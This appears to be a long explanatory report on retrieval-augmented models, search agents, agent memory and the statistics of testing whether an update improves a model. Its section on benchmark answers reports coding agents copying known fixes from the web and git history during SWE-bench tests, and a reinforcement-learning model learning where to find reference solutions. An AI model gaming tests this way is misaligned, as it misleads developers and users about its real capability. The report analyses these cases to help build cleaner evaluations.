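Even on factual questions, much of the benefit of retrieval comes from showing the model a fact at the right moment, including facts it already saw in training. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained their own models and let some of them search documents from their training data. Retrieval from these familiar documents gave 72% to 92% of the gain that came from retrieving unfamiliar ones.

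### Larger collections

Shao and colleagues found that factual accuracy kept rising as the collection grew, with no clear limit. Singh and colleagues found that most of the gain came early. They trained models with between 30 million and 3 billion parameters and fitted their results to a formula of the form

L(N, D, R) = P(N, D) − G(N, D) · log(1 + ηR)

L is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to the correct answer, so lower is better. N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and R the number of tokens in the collection. P is the value of L without retrieval, G measures how much a given model benefits from retrieval, and η is a constant. Because of the logarithm, each extra document helps less than the one before. With one token in the collection per parameter, the models typically had 91% of the largest gain the researchers observed, and collections up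 to 20 times as large added little more.

The two studies used different tasks and measures, which may explain part of the disagreement. Many of Singh and colleagues' benchmarks test common sense or school science, where a modest collection may cover most of what the model needs. Shao and colleagues saw the steadiest improvement on trivia and search-engine questions, where each new document might contain the one fact needed to answer a question.

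The choice of measure also affects which models seem to benefit most. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, retrieval raised the probability of the correct answer more for small models but raised multiple-choice accuracy more for large ones. A small model might raise the probability it gives the correct option from 2% to 10% and still choose another option.

A larger collection of documents can also make a system worse. Wang, Xu and colleagues used 500 questions about a fictional company, starting with 1,144 of its documents, which included everything needed to answer the questions. They then added other company documents in stages until there were 511,959. The questions, the evidence and the most misleading documents stayed the same, so any change in the score came from the added documents. The table gives a combined score for correctness and completeness.

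| Documents | BM25 | Encoder search | Agent searching files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,144 | 74.7 | 58.1 | 77.4 |
| 6,980 | 70.1 | 51.0 | 69.9 |
| 42,587 | 61.2 | 40.7 | 58.9 |
| 131,876 | 55.2 | 36.0 | 50.9 |
| 511,959 | 50.5 | 29.9 | 30.7 |

All three methods lost accuracy, and the agent lost the most. Without an index, it had to explore folders and search the raw files, with a limit of 80 model calls per question. With the full collection, it reached this limit on 31% of questions. Its accuracy also fell on questions where it stayed within the limit, so a higher limit would probably recover only part of the lost accuracy.

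This result is compatible with that of Shao and colleagues, whose collection could add missing evidence as it grew. In the company test, the evidence was complete from the start, so later documents could only make it harder to find. A real update usually does some of both. Adding ten years of old meeting notes to a company's collection may let the system answer a few new questions but make the current policy harder to find.

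Giving the agent an index may prevent much of the decline. *From Delivery to Stateful Exploration* (2026) tested an agent that narrows its candidates within an index instead of scanning the files again for each search. Its accuracy stayed between 70% and 74% as the collection grew eightfold, and its cost changed little. An agent that searched the raw text became less accurate and more expensive, much like the one in the company test. The collection in that test grew 450-fold, so the indexed agent might still become less accurate in a larger collection.

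### The same model with and without search

The clearest way to measure what search adds is to run the same model with and without the search tool. *LiveBrowseComp* does this on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web-research questions. Without tools, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 20.4% correctly at least once in four attempts, and search added 49.4 points. MiniMax M2.5 started at 44.5%, and search added 28.5 points. Their final scores were close, at about 70% and 73%, but DeepSeek got far more of its score from searching.

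Models learn more of the answers to a fixed benchmark such as BrowseComp over time, so its scores become a weaker measure of how well they search. The researchers therefore wrote 335 new questions that depend on little-known facts from the previous 90 days. No model scored above 2% on them without search. With search, eleven models averaged between 28.0% and 43.2% per attempt. People who tried both sets of questions solved 30% of the BrowseComp ones and 31% of the new ones, so the new questions do not seem harder to research.

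Some models also ranked differently on the two sets of questions. GLM 5.1 scored higher than DeepSeek v3.2 on BrowseComp (68.0% to 51.4%) but lower on the recent questions (33.9% to 37.6%). A company that used the older benchmark to choose a model for following current events could therefore pick the wrong one.

### Answers found during tests

A search tool can find a benchmark's answer key as well as useful evidence, because the questions and answers of many benchmarks appear on data-sharing sites, exam forums and study websites. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, measured how often this happened to Tongyi Deep Research, an open search agent, on six sets of medical questions. They ran the agent with and without web search and used a language model to check whether the agent had opened a page containing both the question and its answer.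 The last column, calculated from their counts, gives the share of questions for which it had opened such a page.

| Benchmark | Search off | Search on | Gain (points) | Answer found online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 89.0% | 91.3% | 2.3 | 2.7% |
| MMLU (medical) | 92.0% | 94.9% | 2.9 | 7.7% |
| MedMCQA | 72.5% | 87.3% | 14.9 | 24.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 28.5% | 40.6% | 12.2 | 0.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (medical) | 15.4% | 24.8% | 9.4 | 2.0% |
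| Medbullets | 73.2% | 76.2% | 3.0 | 3.0% |

The last column also gives an upper limit on how many points leaked answers can have added. On MedXpertQA, the agent found the answer to only 0.9% of the questions, so most of the 12.2-point gain must have another source, such as useful medical text. Most of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam must also have another source. On the other four benchmarks, leaked answers could account for the whole gain, though the agent would have got many of the questions with leaked answers right anyway. The limits are approximate, because the checker missed about one in six leaks in a comparison with human reviewers.

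Wang, Zhang and colleagues estimate that contamination raised scores by up to 4%. On Humanity's Last Exam questions, for example, the agent scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% on questions where its search results included no benchmark-related sites. This is weak evidence that contamination inflated the scores, because the two groups of questions may differ in difficulty.

Commercial agents also found benchmark answers. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. This had little effect on its score, which was 99% with search and 97% without. Valyu, which appears to search selected sources such as medical journals, found none of the MedQA answers, but its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, a benchmark made from journal articles.

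Filtering the search results can show how much of a gain depends on such pages. Lyu and colleagues compared Google Search results before and after removing paragraphs that contained 13 consecutive words from the question, and also blocked a popular site for sharing datasets. The gain from search shrank from 6.6 points to 3.0 on MMLU Pro, and from 4.2 points to 1.6 on MMLU.

### Coding agents that found the fix

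Coding benchmarks are especially vulnerable to models looking up the answers, because many of their tasks are real bugs that programmers have since fixed. The fix may be on the project's public website or in its git history, the record of changes to the code. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports that Cursor used an auditing agent to read 731 SWE-bench Pro runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting. The agent concluded that 63% of the successful solutions had retrieved the known fix. Opus found the fix on the web in 57% of the runs and in the git history in 9%.

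Cursor then reran the tests in a stricter harness, which hid the old git history and blocked internet access except to sites that supply software packages.

| System | Benchmark | Standard harness | Strict harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 Max | SWE-bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| Opus 4.8 Max | SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Opus 4.6 Max | SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.3% | 76.1% |
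| GPT-5.5 (extra-high effort) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 77.8% | 74.4% |

Access to the fixes raised the score by less than the 63% figure suggests. If 63% of the successes relied on a retrieved fix, they contributed about 55 of the 87.1 points on SWE-bench Pro. Blocking access removed only 14 points, so Opus could apparently solve roughly three-quarters of those tasks without the fix.

The leak also inflated the measured progress between models. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 beat Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points in the standard harness and by 6.0 in the strict one. More than half of the apparent gain from the new weights came from access that the strict harness removed.

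Cursor has a commercial interest in these results because it sells Composer, which competes with Opus, and promotes its own benchmark built from private code. But Composer had the largest drop of any model on SWE-bench Pro. The audit also has technical limitations. The strict harness blocks online documentation as well as fixes, so some of the drop may come from losing ordinary help. Cursor's copies of the tasks predated a correction that removed future git history from SWE-bench, and the models searched for fixes more often when the prompt told them to keep working without stopping.

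ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026) reports that an audit by Datacurve, a company with a competing benchmark, found the same leak. Datacurve attributed about 18% of Opus 4.7's passes on SWE-bench Pro and 25% of Opus 4.6's to fixes copied from the git history. The Opus 4.6 figure seems to conflict with Cursor's finding that the model lost less than a point in the strict harness. Both could be right if Opus 4.6 could have solved those tasks without copying, but the companies also used different test set-ups.

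The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes similar protections, which hide the git history and block GitHub, the website that hosts many of the projects. The non-profit warns that the official versions of the tasks may still be vulnerable. Superconductor, a company that compares coding agents, also blocked access to fixes in git on its own test. The top-ranked agent, Grok 4.5 running in Cursor, then fell to eighth place, and Composer 2.5 fell from eighth to sixteenth.

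Training can make the problem worse. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by the AI company Poolside, describes a model whose SWE-bench Pro score jumped by 20% over a weekend of reinforcement learning, to about 64%, with no such jump on other benchmarks. The team found that the model could get the reference solutions from the git history. Much of what the model had learned in training was where to find these solutions.

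### When looking something up counts as a capability

Programmers read old code changes, search for error messages and copy published fixes, and a coding agent that does this well is more useful than one that cannot. Jain accepts that some tests should allow access to the internet and git history, because using the material around a project is part of the job. But Jain objects to treating the resulting score as a measure of how well a system can repair a bug that nobody has fixed.

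Whether a lookup counts therefore depends on what the user will have available. A doctor's assistant can reasonably consult a treatment guideline, because the guideline will also be there for the next patient, but a web page with the exam question and its answer will not help with that patient. PubMedQA is a harder case because the answer depends on what the test is for. Finding the journal article behind a question is good research practice if the user wants to know what has been published, but it defeats a test of whether the system can draw its own conclusion from data.

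A score with open access and a score with restricted access can both be valid, as with GPT-6 Astra's two harnesses. Opus 4.8's 87.1% may be closer to the results a company will get if it mostly deals with known bugs in public software. For a company with private code, 73.0% is the better guide, although it may be too low if the company's programmers let the agent read documentation online.

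## What a system learns from its own use

People write most of the documents that a system looks up, but the system can also write notes about its own work and look those up later. This lets it improve from one task to the next while its weights stay fixed. In four studies from 2026, the largest gains came when the same tasks came up again and the feedback included the right answer. Gains were smaller when the tasks changed, and using a lesson on the wrong kind of task could make results worse than using no lesson.

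### From a finished task to a stored lesson

Suppose a bank's agent closes a customer's account when it should have reversed a duplicate charge. Learning from the mistake takes six steps.

1. The agent talks to the customer, uses its tools and finishes the task.
2. Feedback arrives. It may be only a verdict of right or wrong, or it may include the correct actions.
3. The model rereads the conversation together with the feedback and writes a lesson.
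4. The harness stores the lesson outside the model, with a title or question that will help later searches find it.
5. When a similar request comes in, the agent searches the memory, and the harness copies the best matches into the model's input.
6. The system revises the memory by merging duplicates, rating the lessons that helped or misled it, and deleting stale ones.

Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, describe this process and retraining with one equation. With w for the weights, m for what the harness keeps and e for new experience,

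(w′, m′) = U(w, m, e)

where U is the procedure that turns experience into an update. Retraining changes w. An agent with fixed weights has w′ = w, so everything it learns has to go into m, and it benefits only if it finds the right note again and uses it.

Systems store experience in three main forms.

| What the system stores | Example from the bank | What a later task requires |
|---|---|---|
| Past cases | The record of one conversation and the actions that solved it | Finding a similar case and adapting its solution |
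| Written rules | "When a customer was charged twice, reverse the later charge" | Recognising that the condition applies |
| Reusable code | A program that finds duplicate charges and reverses one | Running the program with the right inputs |

A stored past case keeps every detail, including those that mattered only to one customer. A rule is shorter, but the model has to generalize correctly from the case. Code can be tested before the system stores it, but it may stop working when the bank changes its software. The word "skill" can mean either code or a written instruction. Most of the evidence below concerns written rules.

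### Learning from bank customers

In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested written rules on 97 banking tasks from τ-bench. In this benchmark, a language model plays the customer, and success depends on whether the bank's database ends up in the right state. Every version of the agent could use BM25 to search the roughly 700 documents that contain the bank's policies, so the comparison measures what memory adds to ordinary retrieval.

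Each agent made four passes through all 97 tasks, starting with an empty memory. In one condition, the agent learned only whether it had succeeded. After a failure, it could record what to avoid but could not guess at the right action. In another condition, it also received the correct actions after each failure, with a list of how its own actions had differed. It then wrote a rule that named the situation and copied the correct actions exactly. A program rejected any rule that left out an essential detail.

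| Model | Feedback stored in memory | Success per attempt | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | None | 6.4% | 13 |
| Mistral Large | Verdict | 10.3% | 16 |
| Mistral Large | Verdict and correction | 17.0% | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 24.8% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Verdict and correction | 39.7% | 62 |

Mistral Large succeeded 2.6 times as often with corrections as it did without memory, and 1.6 times as often with the verdict alone. Corrections raised Sonnet 5's success rate by more points than Mistral Large's (14.9 against 10.6), but only to 1.6 times its starting rate, because it started much higher.

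These averages include the first pass, when the memory held no lesson about the task being attempted. With corrections, Mistral Large solved 9 tasks on the first pass, then 18, 16 and 23 on the next three. Without memory, it solved 5 to 7 on each pass. The jump after the first pass is good evidence that the stored lessons caused the improvement.

Without memory, Mistral Large failed 84 of the 97 tasks on all four attempts. With corrections, it solved 22 of those at least once, and with verdicts alone it solved 5. Learning from a task's own correction can't explain all 22, because the agent solved three of them on the first pass. The 84 probably include tasks that the agent can sometimes solve but happened to fail four times, so it might have solved a few of them in a second run without memory.

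The corrections contain the right actions, so the memory may have worked mainly as a store of answers. Tablan and colleagues reply that the simulated customer behaves differently each time, and that the agent has to recognise when a rule applies. They also gave each model a frozen copy of the other's memory. Mistral Large reached 28.9% with Sonnet 5's memory, compared with 17.0% while building its own. Sonnet 5 rose from 24.8% to 31.4% with Mistral Large's memory. The rules were therefore clear enough for another model to use, but each model was tested on the same tasks the other had learned from.

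The lessons showed little sign of helping with different tasks. By the end of the first pass, the memory held lessons from most of the other tasks, yet first-pass success was about the same as without memory. Tablan and colleagues suspect this is because each task in the benchmark tends to depend on its own rule. They ran each condition once, and they work for the company that makes Spark, the memory system they tested.

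### When the tasks change

A system in daily use is given new kinds of work. In *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) therefore trained agents on successive groups of 50 tasks. After each group, they tested the agents on separate tasks from every group, including those the agents had not yet trained on. The agents all used Gemini 3.6 Flash with fixed weights, and their only feedback was a verdict after each training task.

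In one of the four streams, the agent queried a series of databases on different topics. In another, the tools stayed the same but the correct procedure changed. A third moved from science experiments to software tools and then to databases, and the last combined several of these changes.

The study compared three ways of learning. ReasoningBank writes a note after each task and later retrieves the most similar one. GEPA rewrites part of the system prompt that all tasks share, and Meta-Harness can rewrite the whole harness. The table gives averages over the four streams, in percentage points relative to the agent's starting accuracy.

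| Method | Gain just after training on a group | Losses while training on other groups | Gain at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | 3.3 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| GEPA | 6.2 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

The middle column counts only drops, including temporary ones before a group's turn, so the last column is not the difference between the other two. All three methods helped on average. GEPA learned the most from each group and lost the most elsewhere. Chen and colleagues conclude that current methods trade stability for new skills, although Meta-Harness both learned less and lost more than ReasoningBank. Most of the tests used 50 tasks with eight runs each, so gaps of a point or two may be noise.

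The clearest losses came from tasks that looked alike but required opposite behaviour. In one group, users left out necessary details and the agent had to ask for them. In the next, users supplied everything, and needless questions counted against the agent. After the first group, GEPA's agent asked for clarification in 29.8% of the test runs that called for it, and its accuracy on that group was 15.5 points above its starting level. During the second group, GEPA replaced the instruction to ask with an instruction to act. The agent then asked in 11.2% of those runs, and the gain shrank to 2.5 points.

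A long prompt can also lose lessons when the model shortens it. In the combined stream, GEPA condensed seven sections on database queries from 3,386 characters to 1,034 when the tasks changed to software tools. A four-point gain on one database had disappeared by the end of the stream.

ReasoningBank avoids overwriting by adding notes instead of replacing them, but it can retrieve the wrong note. It matches requests with an encoder, as ordinary retrieval often does. Requests with and without missing details were as similar to each other as to requests of their own kind, so no similarity threshold could have separated them. At the end of the stream, 52% of the test requests with missing details retrieved a note from the group without missing details, and the gain on these requests had fallen from 12.5 points to 4.5.

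GEPA avoided such losses when the stream moved between very different subjects. It kept its six sections on science experiments word for word and added new sections below them, and the agent forgot nothing it had learned about the experiments. Mixing all the groups together is similar to replay, which can prevent forgetting in a model's weights, but it did not reliably prevent forgetting in the prompt. In the combined stream, mixing the tasks reduced GEPA's final gain from 5.8 points to 0.9, because rules for different tasks still had to share the limited space in one prompt.

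These results conflict less with *Learning on the Job* than they first appear to. That paper's 2.6-fold gain came from corrections on repeated tasks. When Mistral Large was told only whether its answers were right, it gained 3.9 points, close to ReasoningBank's 2.5, although the models and tasks were different.

### A correct lesson on the wrong task

*Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured the harm from misplaced lessons more directly. An agent repaired small programs with errors from nine families, such as boundary, ordering or rotation errors. After each round, the model could revise a written skill of 360 characters, and the system stored the revision only if it passed tests. In the main experiment, every run stored just one revision, a rule about boundaries. One version of the rule told the agent to count values where low ≤ x ≤ high.

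The rule was right for its own family and raised the score on boundary tasks by 0.398, where 1 is perfect. Spread over nine families, this is an average gain of about 0.044. When the agent used the same rule on every task, losses in the other families lowered the average by 0.112. The net effect was

0.044 − 0.112 = −0.068

so the overall score fell from 0.775 to 0.707. When the agent used the rule only on boundary tasks, the score rose to 0.819. Cheng and colleagues kept the lesson and the repaired programs the same in both calculations and changed only which tasks received the lesson. The difference therefore comes entirely from where the agent used it.

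The rule had passed its tests because boundary tasks came first, and no tasks from other families had yet appeared to reveal the damage. Testing a lesson on the task that produced it, or on earlier tasks, cannot show how it will affect later ones.

In a larger experiment with 27 streams in varied order, the agent averaged 0.793 without learning, 0.785 with one shared skill and 0.848 with a separate skill for each family. But the system gave the agent each task's family. When a trained classifier chose the skill from the form of the program's inputs and outputs, the average was 0.810, which kept less than a third of the gain over no learning. Users rarely label their requests, so the lower figure may be closer to what an ordinary product could achieve.

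The experiment also provides little evidence that agents revise their lessons well. All 63 stored skills were the first for their family. The agent returned to a family with a stored skill 17 times but never replaced the skill, either because the tests rejected the proposed replacement or because there was none. With GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger starting model, learning raised the average only from 0.909 to 0.914, which is within the margin of error.

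Cheng and colleagues give a condition for when accepting lessons pays off. Let π be the share of proposed lessons that help, α the share of helpful lessons that pass the tests, and β the share of harmful ones that pass. If a helpful lesson adds G points on average and a harmful one takes away L, the expected change is positive when

π × α × G > (1 − π) × β × L

For example, suppose half the lessons raise the score by 2 points each and the rest lower it by 3 points each. If 80% of the helpful lessons and 10% of the harmful ones pass the tests, each proposed lesson raises the score by 0.65 points on average. If the tests are poor and 60% of both kinds pass, each proposed lesson lowers the score by 0.3 points on average. The gain G and the loss L both have to include the effects on every task where the agent will use the lesson.

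A stricter rule for accepting updates does not always give better results. With separate skills for each family, a looser rule accepted 287 updates instead of 63 and raised the average score to 0.884, although 11 of those updates lowered the next score. With one shared skill, the looser rule did worse than the strict one.

### The Continual Learning Exam

Zhao and colleagues built an exam that tests learning in longer professional work. It has 120 tasks, each with five levels. In one task, the agent compares two versions of a processor design, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts several fixes, checks their security and writes a notice for customers. Later levels build on files and findings from earlier ones. An agent has to pass each level to reach the next, and levels it never reaches count as failures.

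The study ran 17 combinations of harness and model through all 120 tasks in the same order. The models' weights stayed fixed, but the agents could keep notes from one task to the next. In one run, an agent had a single submission per level. In another, an agent whose submission failed got feedback on which category of requirements it had missed and could try once more.

The best combination, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, completed 42.2% of levels with one submission and 47.7% with feedback and a second submission. In the second run, it completed all five levels in 28 of the 120 tasks. Sonnet 5 improved more, from 27.0% to 40.2%. The median gain was 5.3 percentage points, and one combination got worse.

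The exam's design only partly separates learning from initial skill. Fixed weights rule out retraining, and linked levels give the agent something to remember and a reason to use it. But a strong model could solve a later level without learning from the earlier ones. The second run doesn't isolate learning either, because it gives the agent another attempt as well as feedback. Sonnet 5 used 1,009 million tokens in the second run, up from 471 million in the first, so some of its gain may come from doing more work.

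Zhao and colleagues describe a better comparison that resets the agent's memory to its starting state before each task and keeps everything else the same, but they did not run it. The published scores therefore measure how well complete systems do linked tasks, but not how much of that success comes from experience kept between tasks.

Differences between harnesses are also hard to explain. Running the same six models, with two submissions allowed, Hermes-Agent completed an average of 28.2% of levels and OpenClaw completed 16.8%. Hermes-Agent may keep better notes or use tools better, but it also used 1.9 times as many tokens.

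In a sample of 60 submissions, an automatic grader agreed with people on 96.9% of individual requirements, which means about 23 disagreements. One failed requirement fails a whole level, so the grader may agree with people less often on whether a level passes.

### Controls for learning

An agent with a memory also has extra tools, longer prompts and often more computation. Any of these could raise its score even if the agent has learned nothing useful. Three controls can separate these effects.

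| Control | What the agent gets | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Empty memory | The same harness, with no stored experience | Whether experience adds anything to the model's initial skill |
| Shuffled memory | The same notes, assigned to the wrong tasks | Whether the gain depends on what the notes say |
| Equal budget | No stored experience, but the same extra tokens to spend on the task | Whether more computation would have done as well |

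With B for the inference budget and C for measured capability, the gain from learning is

C(learned memory, B) − C(empty memory, B)

The budget B has to include the tokens the agent uses to search its memory and write lessons. Suppose an agent scores 40% with an empty memory and 50% after learning. If the empty-memory agent scores 43% when it can use the same number of extra tokens on its tasks, learning accounts for seven of the ten points.

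Chen and colleagues come closest to a clean comparison with an agent whose memory is empty. They froze the agent at several points, tested it on tasks it had not trained on, and compared the results with the same starting harness. In *Learning on the Job*, the agent without memory also lacked the memory tools and the reminder to use them. The agents with and without memory had similar first-pass results, which suggests that the tools and reminder did little without relevant lessons.

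None of the four studies fully shuffled a learned memory. Cheng and colleagues came closest by deliberately giving the agent the wrong skill. The agent scored 0.686 with the wrong skill, 0.764 with the initial one and 0.862 with the right one. The gain therefore depended on matching the skill to the task, since an instruction of the same length from another family lowered the score.

Cheng and colleagues also ran an agent that made all the extra calls for writing and testing skills but never installed an update. It scored the same as the agent that never tried to learn. This rules out a side effect of the extra calls, but it is a weak test of the budget explanation, because the agent could not use that computation to solve its tasks. A stronger control would let it think longer or make more attempts. More attempts accounted for most of the apparent gain from improved harnesses on Terminal-Bench,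 so memory studies need this comparison too.

### Months of real use

All four studies are short compared with the life of a product. Tablan and colleagues ran 388 conversations in each condition, Chen and colleagues used at most 200 training tasks in a stream, and Cheng and colleagues used 12 rounds. The longest run in the main comparison on the exam took 102 hours of agent time. None of these experiments shows whether gains continue, level off or reverse after thousands of tasks.

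Feedback in the experiments was also unusually good. In the banking test, a program reliably judged every conversation after it ended. In a real bank, a complaint might arrive weeks later, or a satisfied customer might not notice a mistake. Wrong feedback can turn a bad action into a trusted rule, which raises β in the condition above. Tablan and colleagues did not study noisy feedback.

The policies behind the tasks also stayed fixed. If a bank changes its refund policy, a rule the system learned earlier may become wrong, even if many past successes support it. The system needs to notice the change and stop using the rule. In Chen and colleagues' task streams, the kind of work changed, but the right answer to a task the agent had already learned did not. Long use may also weaken the notes that keep an agent's behaviour safe, which these studies did not measure.

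A company may also replace the model and keep the memory. The exchange between Mistral Large and Sonnet 5 suggests that notes can remain useful, but results on some tasks can get worse even when the average improves. On one banking task, Sonnet 5 succeeded in three of four attempts without memory and in none of four with Mistral Large's notes. This is only one of 97 tasks, so the difference could be chance. To detect such losses in a real product, the company would have to test the new model with and without the old notes.

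## Testing whether one update raised capability

A system that scored 60% before an update and 63% after may have improved, or the difference may be due to chance. To find out, a tester makes the update the only difference between two sets of runs and calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least that large.

1. Fix the test. Choose the tasks, harness, inference budget and scoring rule before running anything, along with the memory and processing power of the agent's computer. If the harness is itself the update, keep the model fixed instead.
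2. Elicit both versions equally well. The old version should get as much work on its prompts and settings as the new one.
3. Run both versions several times on the same tasks. Alternate between them, so that busy hours and server faults affect both.
4. Compare the results task by task.
5. Repeat the comparison on fresh tasks that nobody used while developing or tuning either version.

Each run also has to start from a clean copy of its environment. Anthropic found that Claude had gained an unfair advantage in some internal tests by reading the git history from earlier attempts. If a tester runs the new version second, leftovers like these can make it look more capable than the old one.

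### From 60% to 63% on 500 tasks

Suppose each version attempts the same 500 tasks once. The old version solves 300 and the new one 315. If the two scores came from separate sets of tasks, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.60 × 0.40/500 + 0.63 × 0.37/500) ≈ 3.1 percentage points

The rise of 3 points is about one standard error, which gives a p-value of about 0.33. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the two versions were equally capable. Researchers usually want it below 0.05, though this threshold is only a convention.

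This calculation ignores the fact that both versions attempted the same tasks. A task that is hard for one version tends to be hard for the other, so comparing them task by task cancels out much of the variation. Here is one possible set of results.

| | New version solves it | New version fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Old version solves it | 275 | 25 |
| Old version fails it | 40 | 160 |

The update gained 40 tasks and lost 25. The other 435 tasks had the same result both times, so they don't favour either version. If the update had no effect, each of the 65 changed results would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, like the toss of a coin. McNemar's test, published in 1947, measures how lopsided the tosses are:

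(gained − lost)² / (gained + lost)

A value above 3.84 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05. The same 3-point rise can give very different results.

| Gained | Lost | Test value | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 | 6.43 | 0.01 |
| 40 | 25 | 3.46 | 0.06 |
| 64 | 49 | 1.99 | 0.16 |

The formula is an approximation, and calculating the coin-toss probabilities exactly is safer when few results change. The exact calculation gives about 0.02 and 0.08 for the first two rows. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses an exact test for losses only, which halves the p-value when the score has fallen. Anyone testing in only one direction has to choose that direction before seeing the results.

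With several runs of each version, the tester can average each version's scores on each task and subtract the old version's average from the new version's. Let d be this difference for a task and n the number of tasks. The gain is the mean of d across tasks, and its standard error is the standard deviation of d divided by √n. A gain of about two standard errors has a p-value near 0.05.

### How much a score changes between identical runs

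*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much luck affects a coding agent's score. It tested three open models in two harnesses and at two temperature settings, with ten runs of each combination on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Temperature controls how often the software picks a less likely token, and at zero the software should always pick the most likely one.

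The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. A developer who ran each version once could therefore report a gain of several points without having changed anything. The standard deviation between runs was typically 1.5 points, so two single runs of the same agent will differ by 3 points or more about one time in six.

Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the noise, because of the rounding effects described earlier. In two runs at zero, a Qwen model had to add a feature to Django, a web framework, and wrote the same 93 tokens about it. One run then continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first looked in a single file and put its patch in the wrong place. The second searched the whole folder, found the right location and solved the task.

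A temperature of zero can also change what the test measures. In the same harness, one of the models, DeepSWE-preview, solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. Doing so can shift the score, and it may turn random variation into fixed differences between questions, which repeated runs cannot average out.

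An agent's average score can stay steady across runs while its results on individual tasks change a lot. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports six runs of an early coding agent that each solved between 17.3% and 18.7% of the tasks but together solved 32.7%. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, one agent's score on a single task ranged from 0 to 0.679 across runs that all began from the same state.

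Bjarnason and colleagues tested only three models, and neither harness shortened the conversation when it grew long. Many commercial agents do this and work on longer tasks, so their scores may vary more.

### How many tasks and runs a small gain needs

The number of tasks needed depends on how often the two versions disagree. Let f be the share of tasks whose result changes and δ the true gain. Combining Miller's sample-size formula with the variance that Kübler and colleagues derive gives roughly

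n = 7.85 × f / δ²

for an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the 0.05 threshold, with one run per task. The 7.85 comes from those two percentages.

| Share of results that change | 5-point gain | 3-point gain | 1-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 220 tasks | 610 | 5,500 |
| 13% | 410 tasks | 1,130 | 10,200 |
| 23% | 720 tasks | 2,010 | 18,100 |

The first two rows match the examples with 35 and 65 changed results. The last row is probably more realistic for agents. A standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs implies that two runs of the same agent disagree on about 112 of 500 tasks, or 23%. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found a rule of thumb that gives a similar figure, about 24% for models that score near 60%. So for most coding agents, a 3-point gain on 500 tasks is weak evidence that the update raised capability if each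 version was run only once.

Detecting a large gain takes far fewer tasks. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks when an agent is new, because early changes often have obvious effects. In a 30-task test, if the updated system passes ten tasks that the old one failed and fails none that the old one passed, the exact p-value is about 0.002.

Repeated runs reduce the noise without adding tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a typical spread between runs, a tester needs about nine runs of each version to detect a 2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified and 36 to detect a 1-point gain. More runs make the average on the benchmark's 500 tasks more precise, but they don't show whether a different set of 500 would give the same result.

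Wang separates the error due to variation between runs from the error due to the choice of questions. Suppose one model answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and another answers 52. If neither ever changes its answers, repeating the test will always give a 2-point gap. But another 100 questions of the same kind could easily reverse the ranking, because the choice of questions can move a score by about 5 points. If the test is a list of specific problems that someone needs solved, only the variation between runs matters. Most benchmarks are meant to measure a more general ability, so the choice of questions matters too.

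When similar models take the same test, run-to-run noise is often larger than the noise from the choice of questions, so repeating the test can still help a lot. On the 164 programming problems of HumanEval, Wang estimates that the scores of two typical models must differ by 11 points to be statistically significant at the 0.05 level if the scores are treated as independent. Pairing the results by question lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers to each question lowers it to between 2 and 4.

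Related questions provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. MGSM, a mathematics test, has 250 problems, each in ten languages. A model that misunderstands a problem may fail it in all ten, so the 2,500 answers are not independent. Miller found that accounting for related questions made the standard error 1.9 times as large on MGSM, and about three times as large on a reading test with many questions per passage. The same caution applies to coding tasks from the same project.

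Testing an update on many benchmarks also raises the chance of a false positive. If an update has no effect and is tested on 20 independent benchmarks, there is a 64% chance that at least one p-value will fall below 0.05. Kübler and colleagues offer several ways to combine benchmarks into one decision, such as adding up the gained and lost items across all of them. The software library *evalci* (2026) includes paired tests, adjustments for related items and corrections for multiple comparisons.

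### Comparing a system with itself

An A/A test runs the whole comparison on the unchanged system as if it were two versions. Any difference must come from noise or a fault in the procedure.

Kübler and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on 25,282 questions at a temperature of zero. Running the same command again changed the result on 1.31% of the questions, but the average score moved by only 0.02 points. They also served the same weights with different software, on a different chip, and on one chip instead of eight. Each change altered between 2.4% and 2.8% of the results, with no significant drop in the average score.

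The balance between gains and losses matters more than the number of changes. Converting the model to an 8-bit format changed 8.7% of the results but left the average score almost the same. Storing only its intermediate results in 8 bits changed 9.0% and lowered the score by 0.79 points (p ≈ 0.00002).

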